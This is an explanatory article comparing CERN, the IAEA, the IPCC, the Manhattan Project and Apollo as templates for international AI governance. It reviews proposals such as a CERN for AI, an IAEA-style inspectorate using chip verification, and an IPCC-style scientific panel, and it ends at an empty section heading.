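# CERN and other models for AI institutions: the IAEA, the IPCC, the Manhattan Project and Apollo

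## What did CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each do?

CERN is a European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews research on climate change for governments. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo program landed astronauts on the Moon. All five are twentieth-century examples of governments organizing science or technology on a large scale.

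People who want new institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) often name CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC, the Manhattan Project or Apollo as the model. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new international bodies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. People who use a phrase like "a CERN for AI" take the original for granted, but the originals are odder than their reputations suggest. The IAEA, for instance, had no inspection system for its first three and a half years.

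### CERN

By the late 1940s, particle accelerators, the machines physicists use to study the smallest constituents of matter, cost more than any single European country could pay, while the United States was building large ones. CERN's founders also wanted peoples who had just been at war to work together, according to Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former head of CERN, in his chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies by outside experts. The plan took about four years to become a treaty. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* documents the steps, from a message that the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a 1949 conference in Lausanne, through a UNESCO resolution in 1950 and an interim agreement in 1952, to the convention of July 1953.

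Twelve states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953): Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. It took effect on 29 September 1954. Under Article II, the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The same article limits it to work on high-energy particles, cosmic rays and closely related subjects. The duty to publish applies only to the laboratory, and Article III lets a member state withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its own security.

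Each CERN member state sends up to two delegates to the governing Council, usually an official and a scientist, and casts one vote. A simple majority settles most questions. Starting a major new program or appointing a director-general requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires the approval of every member. The director-general may not take instructions from any government.

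Unlike votes, contributions depend on national income. In 2026 Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, and Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together pay 58 percent of the total. The members have reduced this mismatch between votes and contributions over the years. At first they had only a tacit understanding that small payers would not outvote large ones on important financial matters. Since 1991, Llewellyn Smith writes, the committee that advises the Council on money has also needed support from states paying a set share of the budget, initially 55 percent and later 70. The threshold was 51 percent for the annual report of June 2026. On hard questions, delegates mostly negotiate until they agree instead of holding a formal vote.

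CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associate members. The newest member, Slovenia, joined in 2025, and Israel is the only full member outside Europe. The United States and Japan are observers. CERN has set its members' contributions for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs. It spent 1.40 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The full cost of the science is higher, because outside funding agencies pay for much of the experiments.

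CERN gives its members machines and physics research. It runs the Large Hadron Collider, the world's highest-energy collider, where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. Its staff also invented the World Wide Web. In 2025 the collider's four main experiments submitted 253 papers. The work is slow. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that the Council hopes to be ready by 2028 to decide whether to build the next large accelerator. Politics also affects the laboratory, despite its openness. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council chose to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus once their agreements ran out in 2024.

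### The IAEA

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA as a clearinghouse that would take in nuclear material from the advanced nuclear states and supply it to others for medicine, farming, research and power. He hoped to reduce the stock available for bombs and prevent new weapons programs. According to Trevor Findlay's chapter on the IAEA in the Microsoft volume, the clearinghouse never opened because more states started their own nuclear programs and the United States, followed by the Soviet Union, began supplying partners directly.

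The IAEA's statute, which took effect on 29 July 1957 after 18 ratifications, kept both tasks. It obliges the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it is able, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. In a 1965 document reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the agency explained that the two tasks belong together because the technology of peaceful nuclear energy is closely coupled with the technology for making weapons material. Helping a state with peaceful nuclear energy therefore also brings it closer to being able to make weapons material.

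The IAEA uses inspections and accounting, called safeguards, to check that no nuclear material goes from peaceful uses into weapons. States declare what nuclear material they hold and where. About 200 inspectors check those declarations on site, using seals, cameras, laboratory samples and satellite images.

Governments granted these powers in stages. *The Agency's Safeguards* (IAEA, 1961) records that the agency's Board approved the first safeguards system on 31 January 1961. That system covered only small reactors until it was extended in 1964. Like the broader system of 1965, it applied to particular items, not to a country's whole nuclear industry. Even the United States, the agency's main sponsor, hesitated to rely on the agency. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) reports that American officials disagreed in 1958 over whether the IAEA should monitor US nuclear exports to Western Europe.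 The officials who preferred Euratom, the Western Europeans' own nuclear organization, won.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, greatly expanded the IAEA's safeguards. Under it, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) accepted no such duty. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty, though all three belong to the IAEA and can sit on its Board.

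In 1991 the discovery of a secret weapons program in Iraq showed that the IAEA, though good at checking what states declared, was poor at finding what they hid. Its Board responded in 1997, forty years after the statute, with the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it gives the agency more information and lets inspectors into more places. This makes undeclared material and activities much easier to detect, according to PNNL, a US government laboratory. Adoption is voluntary. Most states have signed up, but Findlay lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among the exceptions.

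The 35-member Board of Governors holds power in the agency. It decides most matters by simple majority, and no state has a veto. The Board can find a state in breach of its safeguards obligations and report it to the UN Security Council, as it has done with Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The Council then decides on any punishment, which any of its five permanent members can veto. The agency publishes its safety standards and its budget but keeps confidential much of what inspectors learn about a country's plants.

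The IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024) gives 180 members as of November 2024, and ABC 17 News reported 181 in December 2025. North Korea, which left in 1994, is the only country to have withdrawn and not rejoined. The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, unchanged in cash terms from 2025, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Verification takes 39 percent of the operating portion. Promotional work takes another 29 percent, covering nuclear power, other nuclear techniques and the management of aid to developing countries. The aid itself is on top of the regular budget and is expected to total €129.1 million.

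### The IPCC

The IPCC assesses climate science by reviewing existing research, and it informs governments without telling them what to do. It does not run a laboratory or carry out inspections. In 1985, experts from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria and called for regular assessments of how rising carbon dioxide would affect the climate. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the panel in 1988. Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, who wrote the IPCC chapter in the Microsoft volume, say the panel is intergovernmental because countries such as the United States wanted some control over the assessments.

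Governments exercise that control through the summaries. Scientists, whom the IPCC does not pay, review the published literature and write reports that run to thousands of pages. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. The scientists then condense each report into a Summary for Policymakers, which delegates from the member governments go through line by line. Scientists stay in the room to check that any new wording still fits the full report. Approval requires consensus, so one government can delay or weaken a sentence, but it cannot insert a finding that the evidence in the report does not support. Governments then find it hard to disown a text their own delegates approved.

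All 195 member governments have a say in this. The finished reports are public, but drafts stay confidential until publication and the press may not attend the approval sessions. The panel is cheap, typically costing several million Swiss francs a year, which governments contribute voluntarily. The main expense is the authors' time, which their employers mostly pay for.

The IPCC has published a round of reports every five to seven years since 1990. The first round helped bring about the UN climate convention of 1992. A special report in 2018 found that to have a good chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, the world had to halve emissions by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050. Countries, cities and companies have relied on those figures since. But the IPCC cannot make anyone act on its findings, and annual emissions rose from the equivalent of about 38 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 1988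 to almost 55 billion in 2022.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were national crash programs, in which one government concentrates money and authority on reaching a technical goal quickly. Fear of a rival drove both. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee physicists warned Washington that Germany might build a bomb. The US Army took over the American bomb effort in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and materials, but Americans ran the project.

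Most of the roughly 130,000 people working on the Manhattan Project at its peak did not know what they were making, and Congress voted the money with only a few of its leaders informed. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the bomb's design. The United States had been racing Germany, but the German program never came close to building a bomb, and Germany surrendered before the first test on 16 July 1945. The work continued, and in August the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. By the end of that year the project had cost about $2 billion. More than four-fifths had gone to the plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made the uranium and plutonium, and only a small share to the Los Alamos laboratory.

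The United States ran Apollo in competition with the Soviet Union, which put the first human in orbit in April 1961. Six weeks later President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home by the end of the decade. NASA, a civilian agency, ran the program, and Congress debated its budget in public every year. Congress also held public hearings after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. Hundreds of millions of people watched the first landing on television in July 1969. By December 1972 six crews had landed and brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, which NASA shared with scientists abroad. NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion.

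The Manhattan Project and Apollo were each run by one state with a rival, and each had a goal so definite that nobody could dispute whether the project had reached it. But the Manhattan Project was a military project that kept its existence secret, whereas Apollo was civilian, and much of its value to the United States came from other countries watching it.

### The five side by side

The costs below can't be compared directly, because CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC spend money every year with no end date, while the figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo are totals that are not adjusted for inflation.

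| | Function | Members | Secrecy | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Shared laboratory for particle physics | 25 states (2026) | No military work; duty to publish results | CHF 1.23 billion in member contributions (2026) | Accelerators, the Higgs boson, the World Wide Web |
| IAEA | Promotes nuclear energy and checks its use | 180 states (November 2024) | Public standards; confidential inspection data | €442.1 million regular budget (2026) | Safeguards, safety standards, technical aid |
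| IPCC | Assesses climate research | 195 governments | Public reports; confidential drafts | Typically some millions of Swiss francs a year, plus unpaid authors | Assessment reports and summaries that governments approve |
| Manhattan Project | Building an atomic bomb | United States, with British and Canadian help | Secret, military | About $2 billion (to the end of 1945) | The first atomic bombs |
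| Apollo | Landing people on the Moon | United States | Largely public, civilian | $25.4 billion (reported in 1973) | Six landings, 382 kg of lunar samples |

CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC are international bodies that still operate. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were national projects that ended within a few years of reaching their goals.

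## What does "a CERN for AI" mean, and where does the 2023 review place it?

Some people who call for a CERN for AI want a laboratory that several states fund together and that shares everything it learns. Others want a laboratory that guards its discoveries and is the only place in the world allowed to build the most powerful systems. In their 2023 review, Maas and Villalobos put both ideas in the same category. European officials have since used the CERN name for projects that fit neither description.

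### The review's seven models

*International AI Institutions* covers only proposals for new international bodies. Maas and Villalobos left out plans to use one country's rules to influence others, to apply existing international law to AI, or to give new tasks to organizations such as the G20. They thought new institutions might cope better with the novelty and stakes of advanced AI. But they warned that people who draw analogies with organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since. Governments now tend to extend the rules and bodies they already have.

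The review sorts institutions into seven models by what they do. Across the seven, Maas and Villalobos counted 35 commonly cited examples, 24 promising but little-explored ones, and 49 proposals for AI institutions.

| Model | What the institution does | Commonly cited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know about an issue | IPCC |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on how to respond | UN climate conferences, OECD, G7, G20 |
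| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules | World Trade Organization, International Civil Aviation Organization, IAEA |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Stops dangerous or illegal activities | IAEA, arms control treaties |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Limits shocks and warns of emergencies | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pools effort on a shared problem | CERN, the ITER fusion project, the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project |
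| Distribution of benefits and access | Gives more people the use of a technology | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

The review places the IPCC and CERN under one model each, but the IAEA under four. The IAEA is one of several examples of a regulator and the most prominent example of an enforcer. Its fuel bank shows how an institution can share a risky technology with conditions attached. The review also suggests the procedure for reporting nuclear accidents under a 1986 IAEA convention as a less explored example of emergency response.

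The review's examples exclude Apollo because it was a national program and the review covers international bodies. The Manhattan Project appears only in criticism by Kaushik and Korda, who consider it a poor model for AI safety research.

### What the laboratory would do

In the joint research model, states work together on a shared problem. Most such institutions would speed up the development of a technology to avoid a race, and others would speed up work on safety. The proposals Maas and Villalobos collected differ in what the laboratory would study, who could join and who could see the results.

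Philipp Slusallek, scientific director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, used the phrase "CERN for AI" for an open project in which collaborators would share data and knowledge freely to speed up the development and use of AI. LAION, a group that promotes open-source AI, called for the United States and its allies to build a supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 AI accelerator chips. Democratically elected institutions from the participating countries would oversee it. These two proposals come closest to CERN itself, since CERN has to publish its results.

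Proposals also differ on which countries should belong to such a laboratory. Daniel Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University suggested an institute for the United States and like-minded allies. Fischer and Wenger would begin with like-minded states but eventually open their "neutral hub" to all countries. Kemp and colleagues wanted a UN research organization that would build AI in the public interest, and others argue that including every UN member from the start might make conflict less likely. CERN itself began with twelve European members and grew gradually, which is closest to Fischer and Wenger's plan.

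Charlotte Stix proposed a more distributed institution, a "European Artificial Intelligence megaproject" in which a headquarters would oversee collaborations and obtain shared inputs at lower cost while a network of affiliated laboratories did most of the research. This departure from CERN is sensible because physicists have to gather around a collider, which can't be divided, whereas researchers can use a data center from anywhere. An AI laboratory therefore has less need of a single site, unless its work must be kept secret.

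In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an AI Safety Project, a safety research laboratory modeled on CERN and ITER. It would recruit leading experts to work out how to make advanced AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. It would have its own engineers and a large supply of compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Leading AI companies would give it access to their models by agreement. Ho and colleagues argued that safety research is a public good, so companies and countries may each spend too little on it.

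Unlike CERN, the project Ho and colleagues described would not have to be purely intergovernmental. Because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, they expected the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it at first, with broader membership later. The project would publish its safety findings. Member states could jointly own other, commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Ho and colleagues compared this arrangement to CERN's practice.

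### An international monopoly

Two of the proposals in the review would go much further and create an international monopoly, in which only one international body may carry out a dangerous activity. Daniel Dewey discussed a joint project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, though he admitted that it might be politically impossible. Miotti's Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would run the world's only advanced AI facility, focus on safety, and release breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe. Everyone else would have to stop building AI systems above a set amount of compute.

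The precedent for these proposals is the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group of American officials and advisers, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mining, so that no country could do this work alone. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June, adding that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the authority was never created. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a more modest role, inspecting nuclear industries that countries run themselves.

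CERN has never had a monopoly. Its members kept their national physics laboratories, and the United States built competing accelerators. MAGIC would also hold back discoveries that CERN would have to publish. Most importantly, MAGIC depends on a worldwide ban that somebody would have to enforce. This would be the hardest part to negotiate, and the label "a CERN for AI" leaves it out. Maas and Villalobos note that some joint research proposals include elements of an enforcing institution.

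### Objections to a shared laboratory

Maas and Villalobos found few sustained critiques of the joint research model. This is only weak evidence in its favor, because they also found that most proposals, across all seven models, were vague about the features an institution would need, and vague proposals are hard to criticize.

The most developed objections in the review come from Ho and colleagues, who had themselves proposed a laboratory, the AI Safety Project. They worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems. Researchers may understand a system better when they work beside the people who make it, and the companies need their own safety experts. Ho and colleagues suggested giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles, and thought the problem might shrink if safety work became a separate profession.

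Their second worry was leaks. A researcher with access to a company's model might copy its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), imitate it by studying its outputs, or work out how to build another. Companies might therefore refuse to give enough access, and if they did give it, dangerous technology might spread. Ho and two of the coauthors were well placed to see this difficulty because they worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to open its models. Restricting membership, dividing up information and matching access to the task would all help. Researchers can test a model for dangerous behavior through an ordinary online interface, while those who study its inner workings need the weights but can often use an older model. Ho and colleagues still left open whether the project would be the best way to improve safety.

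Chatham House, a London think tank, discussed both worries in an essay written after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and described more fully what a safety laboratory could offer. The laboratory could compare models from several companies, which no single company can do. It could also produce reliability tests, auditing tools and data for detecting bias, which companies have little reason to fund. Academics could work on advanced AI there instead of at a large technology company. A council in which each state has one vote, as at CERN, would make it harder for companies or any one government to take control of the laboratory.

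Chatham House also saw limits that better management would not remove. Some harms appear only when people put a system to a particular use, so tests on the model itself will miss them. AI safety involves values as well as engineering, and particle physics offers little guidance on values. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, whose rivalry makes a new international body harder to start than it was after 1945. The essay called a CERN for AI a credible way to do some kinds of safety research, but said it could prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

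Access is the most serious of these problems, and the one where the analogy with CERN is weakest. CERN owns its colliders and decides who uses them. A laboratory that only studies AI safety would depend on companies for the models it studies. Chatham House noted that companies had voluntarily promised to give selected researchers access, but doubted how much these promises would mean without legal requirements. A laboratory could avoid this dependence by building its own advanced models, but that would cost far more.

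### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

In *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed the expensive option, an institution for general-purpose AI that people can trust. It would do basic research on how AI systems work and how to make them reliable, turn promising ideas into large models, develop uses for them, and improve the hardware. At least a quarter of its computing and staff budget would go to basic research, so that short-term projects don't crowd it out. The laboratory should eventually be able to advance the world's most powerful AI systems, and it should strengthen Europe's economy from the start.

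The proposed laboratory would cost an estimated €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, making its annual spending roughly seven times CERN's. The EU, member countries and companies would provide most of the money, and the laboratory would earn some by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. The founding members would be EU states and their close neighbors, plus partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Member states would keep ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing systems.

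Petropoulos and colleagues modeled the way research would run on ARPA rather than CERN. ARPA, the US defense research agency now called DARPA, gives program directors wide freedom to fund risky ideas outside the agency. Petropoulos and colleagues added in-house teams for work that needs security or close collaboration. They would accept a success rate of about one program in ten if the successes were large enough. They also proposed different levels of membership, partly to protect sensitive technology. Their plan keeps CERN's arrangement of states pooling money and sharing control, but drops most of the openness that Slusallek wanted.

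It is less clear whether the laboratory could catch up with the leading companies. Reddel and Pataki argued earlier, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, that to compete by 2026 it would probably need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, on no more than five linked campuses. In the later blueprint, they and three colleagues took some comfort from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had done well with comparatively little money. But if scale matters less than they first thought, the case for spending €30 billion is weaker too, unless the laboratory does research that companies neglect. The blueprint's best answer to this objection is its emphasis on basic research into trustworthy AI.

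### What the EU has funded under the CERN name

European officials have used the comparison for two different projects. In March 2024, scientific advisers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" (Renda, 2024, *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the idea that July while seeking a second term. In February 2025, she called a public-private partnership to build very large data centers, known as AI gigafactories, "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025).

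The scientific project became the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) describes it as a virtual institute that coordinates computing power, data, talent and research funding. It aims to improve AI and to help scientists in other fields use it. The Commission launched a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research program. A further €600 million from Horizon Europe is to buy researchers time on the gigafactories, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025). That announcement does not mention CERN. A month earlier, however, *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), published on EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, had presented RAISE as a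 planned "CERN for AI".

Science|Business (2025) reported from the launch that officials described RAISE as a way to connect existing laboratories. It will not have a new one. Nathan Benaich, an investor who helps write an annual report on the AI industry, still could not tell what RAISE was in concrete terms after attending three sessions on it. University leaders were more welcoming but wanted more money. Some attendees complained that much of the funding might not reach projects until 2028 or 2029. *The RAISE trilemma*, from the Centre for Future Generations, called for an independent institution with both a network and a central hub for basic AI research. The Centre's blueprint would cost about 300 times as much as the pilot.

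By late 2026 RAISE had grown a little. It was still in its pilot phase at the end of August, when the Commission was recruiting an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The RAISE Hub opened on 15 October and gives researchers a single place to find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). The Commission invited companies and foundations to contribute models, computing time or data. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

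The gigafactories are a much larger undertaking. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid to build seven of them, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract €20 billion more from private investors. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, puts the money committed at only about €1 billion and notes that the chips would still be American. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

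Each gigafactory would have as many chips as LAION wanted for its whole facility, and all seven together would cost about as much as the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory. But companies would build these data centers, and many businesses and scientists would use them for their own purposes. CERN's members decide together what to build and which physics program to pursue, whereas the gigafactories have no common research program. RAISE is supposed to coordinate research but has only a small budget of its own.

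## What could an IAEA or an IPCC for AI do that a CERN could not?

Suppose a company is about to spend several months training an AI model that foreign governments fear, perhaps because they expect it to make cyberattacks much easier. Those governments' options during that time depend on which kind of institution they have set up.

Researchers at a CERN for AI could study the danger by experimenting on their own models, or on older ones the company had shared, and might find ways to make the new model safer. But they could not force the company to adopt those methods or to let them in. The laboratory would also need a budget before it could do any of this work, and a very large one if it built advanced models itself.

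An IAEA for AI could send inspectors to the data center to check whether the company had declared the training run, protected the model against theft and carried out the required safety tests. If the company had broken the rules, the agency could tell other governments, which would then have to decide how to respond. The agency would need a treaty that the company's home country had joined, and something physical to inspect.

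An IPCC for AI could tell every government what researchers know about models of this kind. It would not need the home country's permission, and its findings might persuade that country to step in. But it could only assess existing research, and at the IPCC's usual pace, its report would appear years after the company had finished training.

### The case for inspectors

The best-known proposal for an IAEA for AI came from OpenAI, one of the companies the agency would inspect. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than AGI. An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict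 releases. Tracking compute and energy use would make this more practical. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them before an international agency existed.

OpenAI wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and let countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. It also wanted no licenses or audits for models well below the threshold, and it thought the risks of 2023's systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore have placed little burden on the products OpenAI was then selling. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea (Klein and Patrick, 2024, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*).

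*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a much more detailed proposal than OpenAI's statement did. Like the IAEA, Belfield's International AI Agency would both promote a technology and check how people use it. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The institutes would agree on common tests, which governments would turn into shared standards. At first the agency would only check whether companies had published the safety documents they had promised. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and eventually inspectors might visit the largest data centers.

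Countries would also need a reason to join, so Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found in compliance. Stockpiling chips would not let a country ignore the rules for long, because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within a few years. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, since it would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

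*International AI Institutions* describes a less intrusive arrangement proposed by Trager and colleagues. Their agency would certify countries that regulate AI properly, and each country's own officials would inspect its companies. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and products that contain AI from them. Companies would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors might steal their secrets, but other governments would have to trust the home country's officials.

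### Objections and replies

IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, so critics conclude that nuclear-style safeguards won't work for AI. Stewart, one of the critics in the 2023 review, thinks the IAEA's advisory missions are a better example to follow, because they assess how well a country has prepared to protect its nuclear facilities without trying to account for every gram of material.

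Belfield replies that training is physical even if its result is not. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Few companies could supply the equipment, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three firms. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods under joint export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, without learning what the chips were computing. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

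This is a good reply for the case at the start of this section, where a company is preparing a very large training run. It is much weaker once somebody has copied or published the finished model, a problem with no close parallel in the nuclear world. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centers unnecessary. OpenAI itself noted in 2023 that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, so a fixed compute threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous projects.

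Another objection is that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Klein and Patrick add that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted nuclear restraint because each could destroy the other, and nothing comparable yet restrains competition over AI. Belfield sees more agreement than the critics do, at least that frontier models could threaten national security. He expects tests of actual models to settle some of the remaining disagreements.

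But even Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that also includes China. The US and Chinese governments distrust each other, China objects to American export controls on chips, and the United States and its allies fear Chinese espionage. An agency without China could do little about a Chinese model its members feared, beyond helping to keep chips out of China. It would work better among countries that already trust each other, but inspections matter less there.

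Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an international AI agency in 2021, but in *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) saw no political appetite for anything nearly as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, does not mention an agency. Chesterman also pointed out that the UN is badly suited to dealing directly with companies, which build most advanced AI.

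OpenAI's proposal depends on a point at which closer checks should begin, but the vocabulary for marking that point has become a problem. The US government has been pressing its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and an executive order of September 2026 gives the two terms the same meaning. Bello (2026) objects in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that if every AI system counts as superintelligence, the word can no longer mark where closer checks should begin.

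The IAEA also took forty years, from 1957 to 1997, to gain the inspection powers it has today. Belfield finds this encouraging because a weak agency with narrow rules grew into a respected one, though he admits that an AI agency might also take decades. Starting small makes an agency easier to agree on, but it might gain strong powers too late. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier models every one or two years, so 20 to 40 generations could pass in the time the IAEA needed.

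People also disagree about whether the IAEA has succeeded. Watson, quoted by Belfield, thinks it has "already failed" as a model. Belfield says most assessments are favorable, and Klein and Patrick call its overall record impressive despite North Korea. The agency's main weakness has been finding secret nuclear programs. An AI agency might be better at finding secret projects if the largest data centers remain as easy to spot as Belfield expects.

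### What Hatz's review found

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including the first years of the atomic age, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and domestic safety rules. The IAEA comes up often, and supporters like its combination of standards, inspections and technical help. But most of the analyses also stress how different AI is from nuclear technology, and many reject copying any single institution. Hatz looked for works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, so these doubts come largely from people who think the comparison is worth making.

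Hatz argues that people can learn from an analogy without using it as a template. Concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, help people describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI will probably look unfair to its rivals too. Equally ambitious ideas for AI are easier to raise because governments once seriously discussed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control.

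This is a convincing reason to study the IAEA but not to build another one, since a reader could accept everything Hatz says and conclude that the main lesson is not to try. The review's most practical finding is that researchers who doubt that anyone can monitor software have turned to monitoring chips instead.

### The case for a scientific panel

The idea of an IPCC for AI is older than OpenAI's proposal. In 2018 France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, which became the Global Partnership on AI and had 29 members by 2024. Klein and Patrick judged that it had not gained the authority its founders wanted. Other proposals in the 2023 review would add to the IPCC model. Kemp and colleagues suggested an assessment every three years, with quick studies of urgent issues in between. Mulgan and colleagues wanted a worldwide database of AI incidents and a register of the most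 important systems.

Roberts objected that the IPCC built on earlier work. Almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before it, and scientists still agree less about some of the risks of AI. A new panel might therefore publicize their disagreements without resolving them. That could still help a government that has heard only one side, but would give it less reason to act. Klein and Patrick saw an advantage in the IPCC's refusal to recommend policies, because governments that regulate AI very differently could accept the same report.

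Klein and Patrick worried that an AI report that went through the IPCC's rounds of drafting and approval would be out of date when it appeared. They suggested separate panels for separate subjects, along with a way to warn governments of new dangers immediately. But faster reports would leave less time for the wide participation that gives the IPCC much of its authority.

Access to data is a harder problem. AI researchers often need a company's permission to study its models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked, according to figures Chesterman cites. The most capable models are often unreleased, as Bello notes, so published research may describe weaker systems than the ones that worry governments.

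Bak-Coleman and colleagues hoped an intergovernmental panel would be influential enough to persuade companies to share data. Klein and Patrick proposed standing agreements with the companies, whose employees would presumably also help write the reports. Their involvement would bring in expertise, but it would also give companies influence over evidence that governments might use to regulate them. An inspectorate with a legal right to enter data centers could collect better information, but it might have to keep much of it confidential, as the IAEA does.

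### What exists in late 2026

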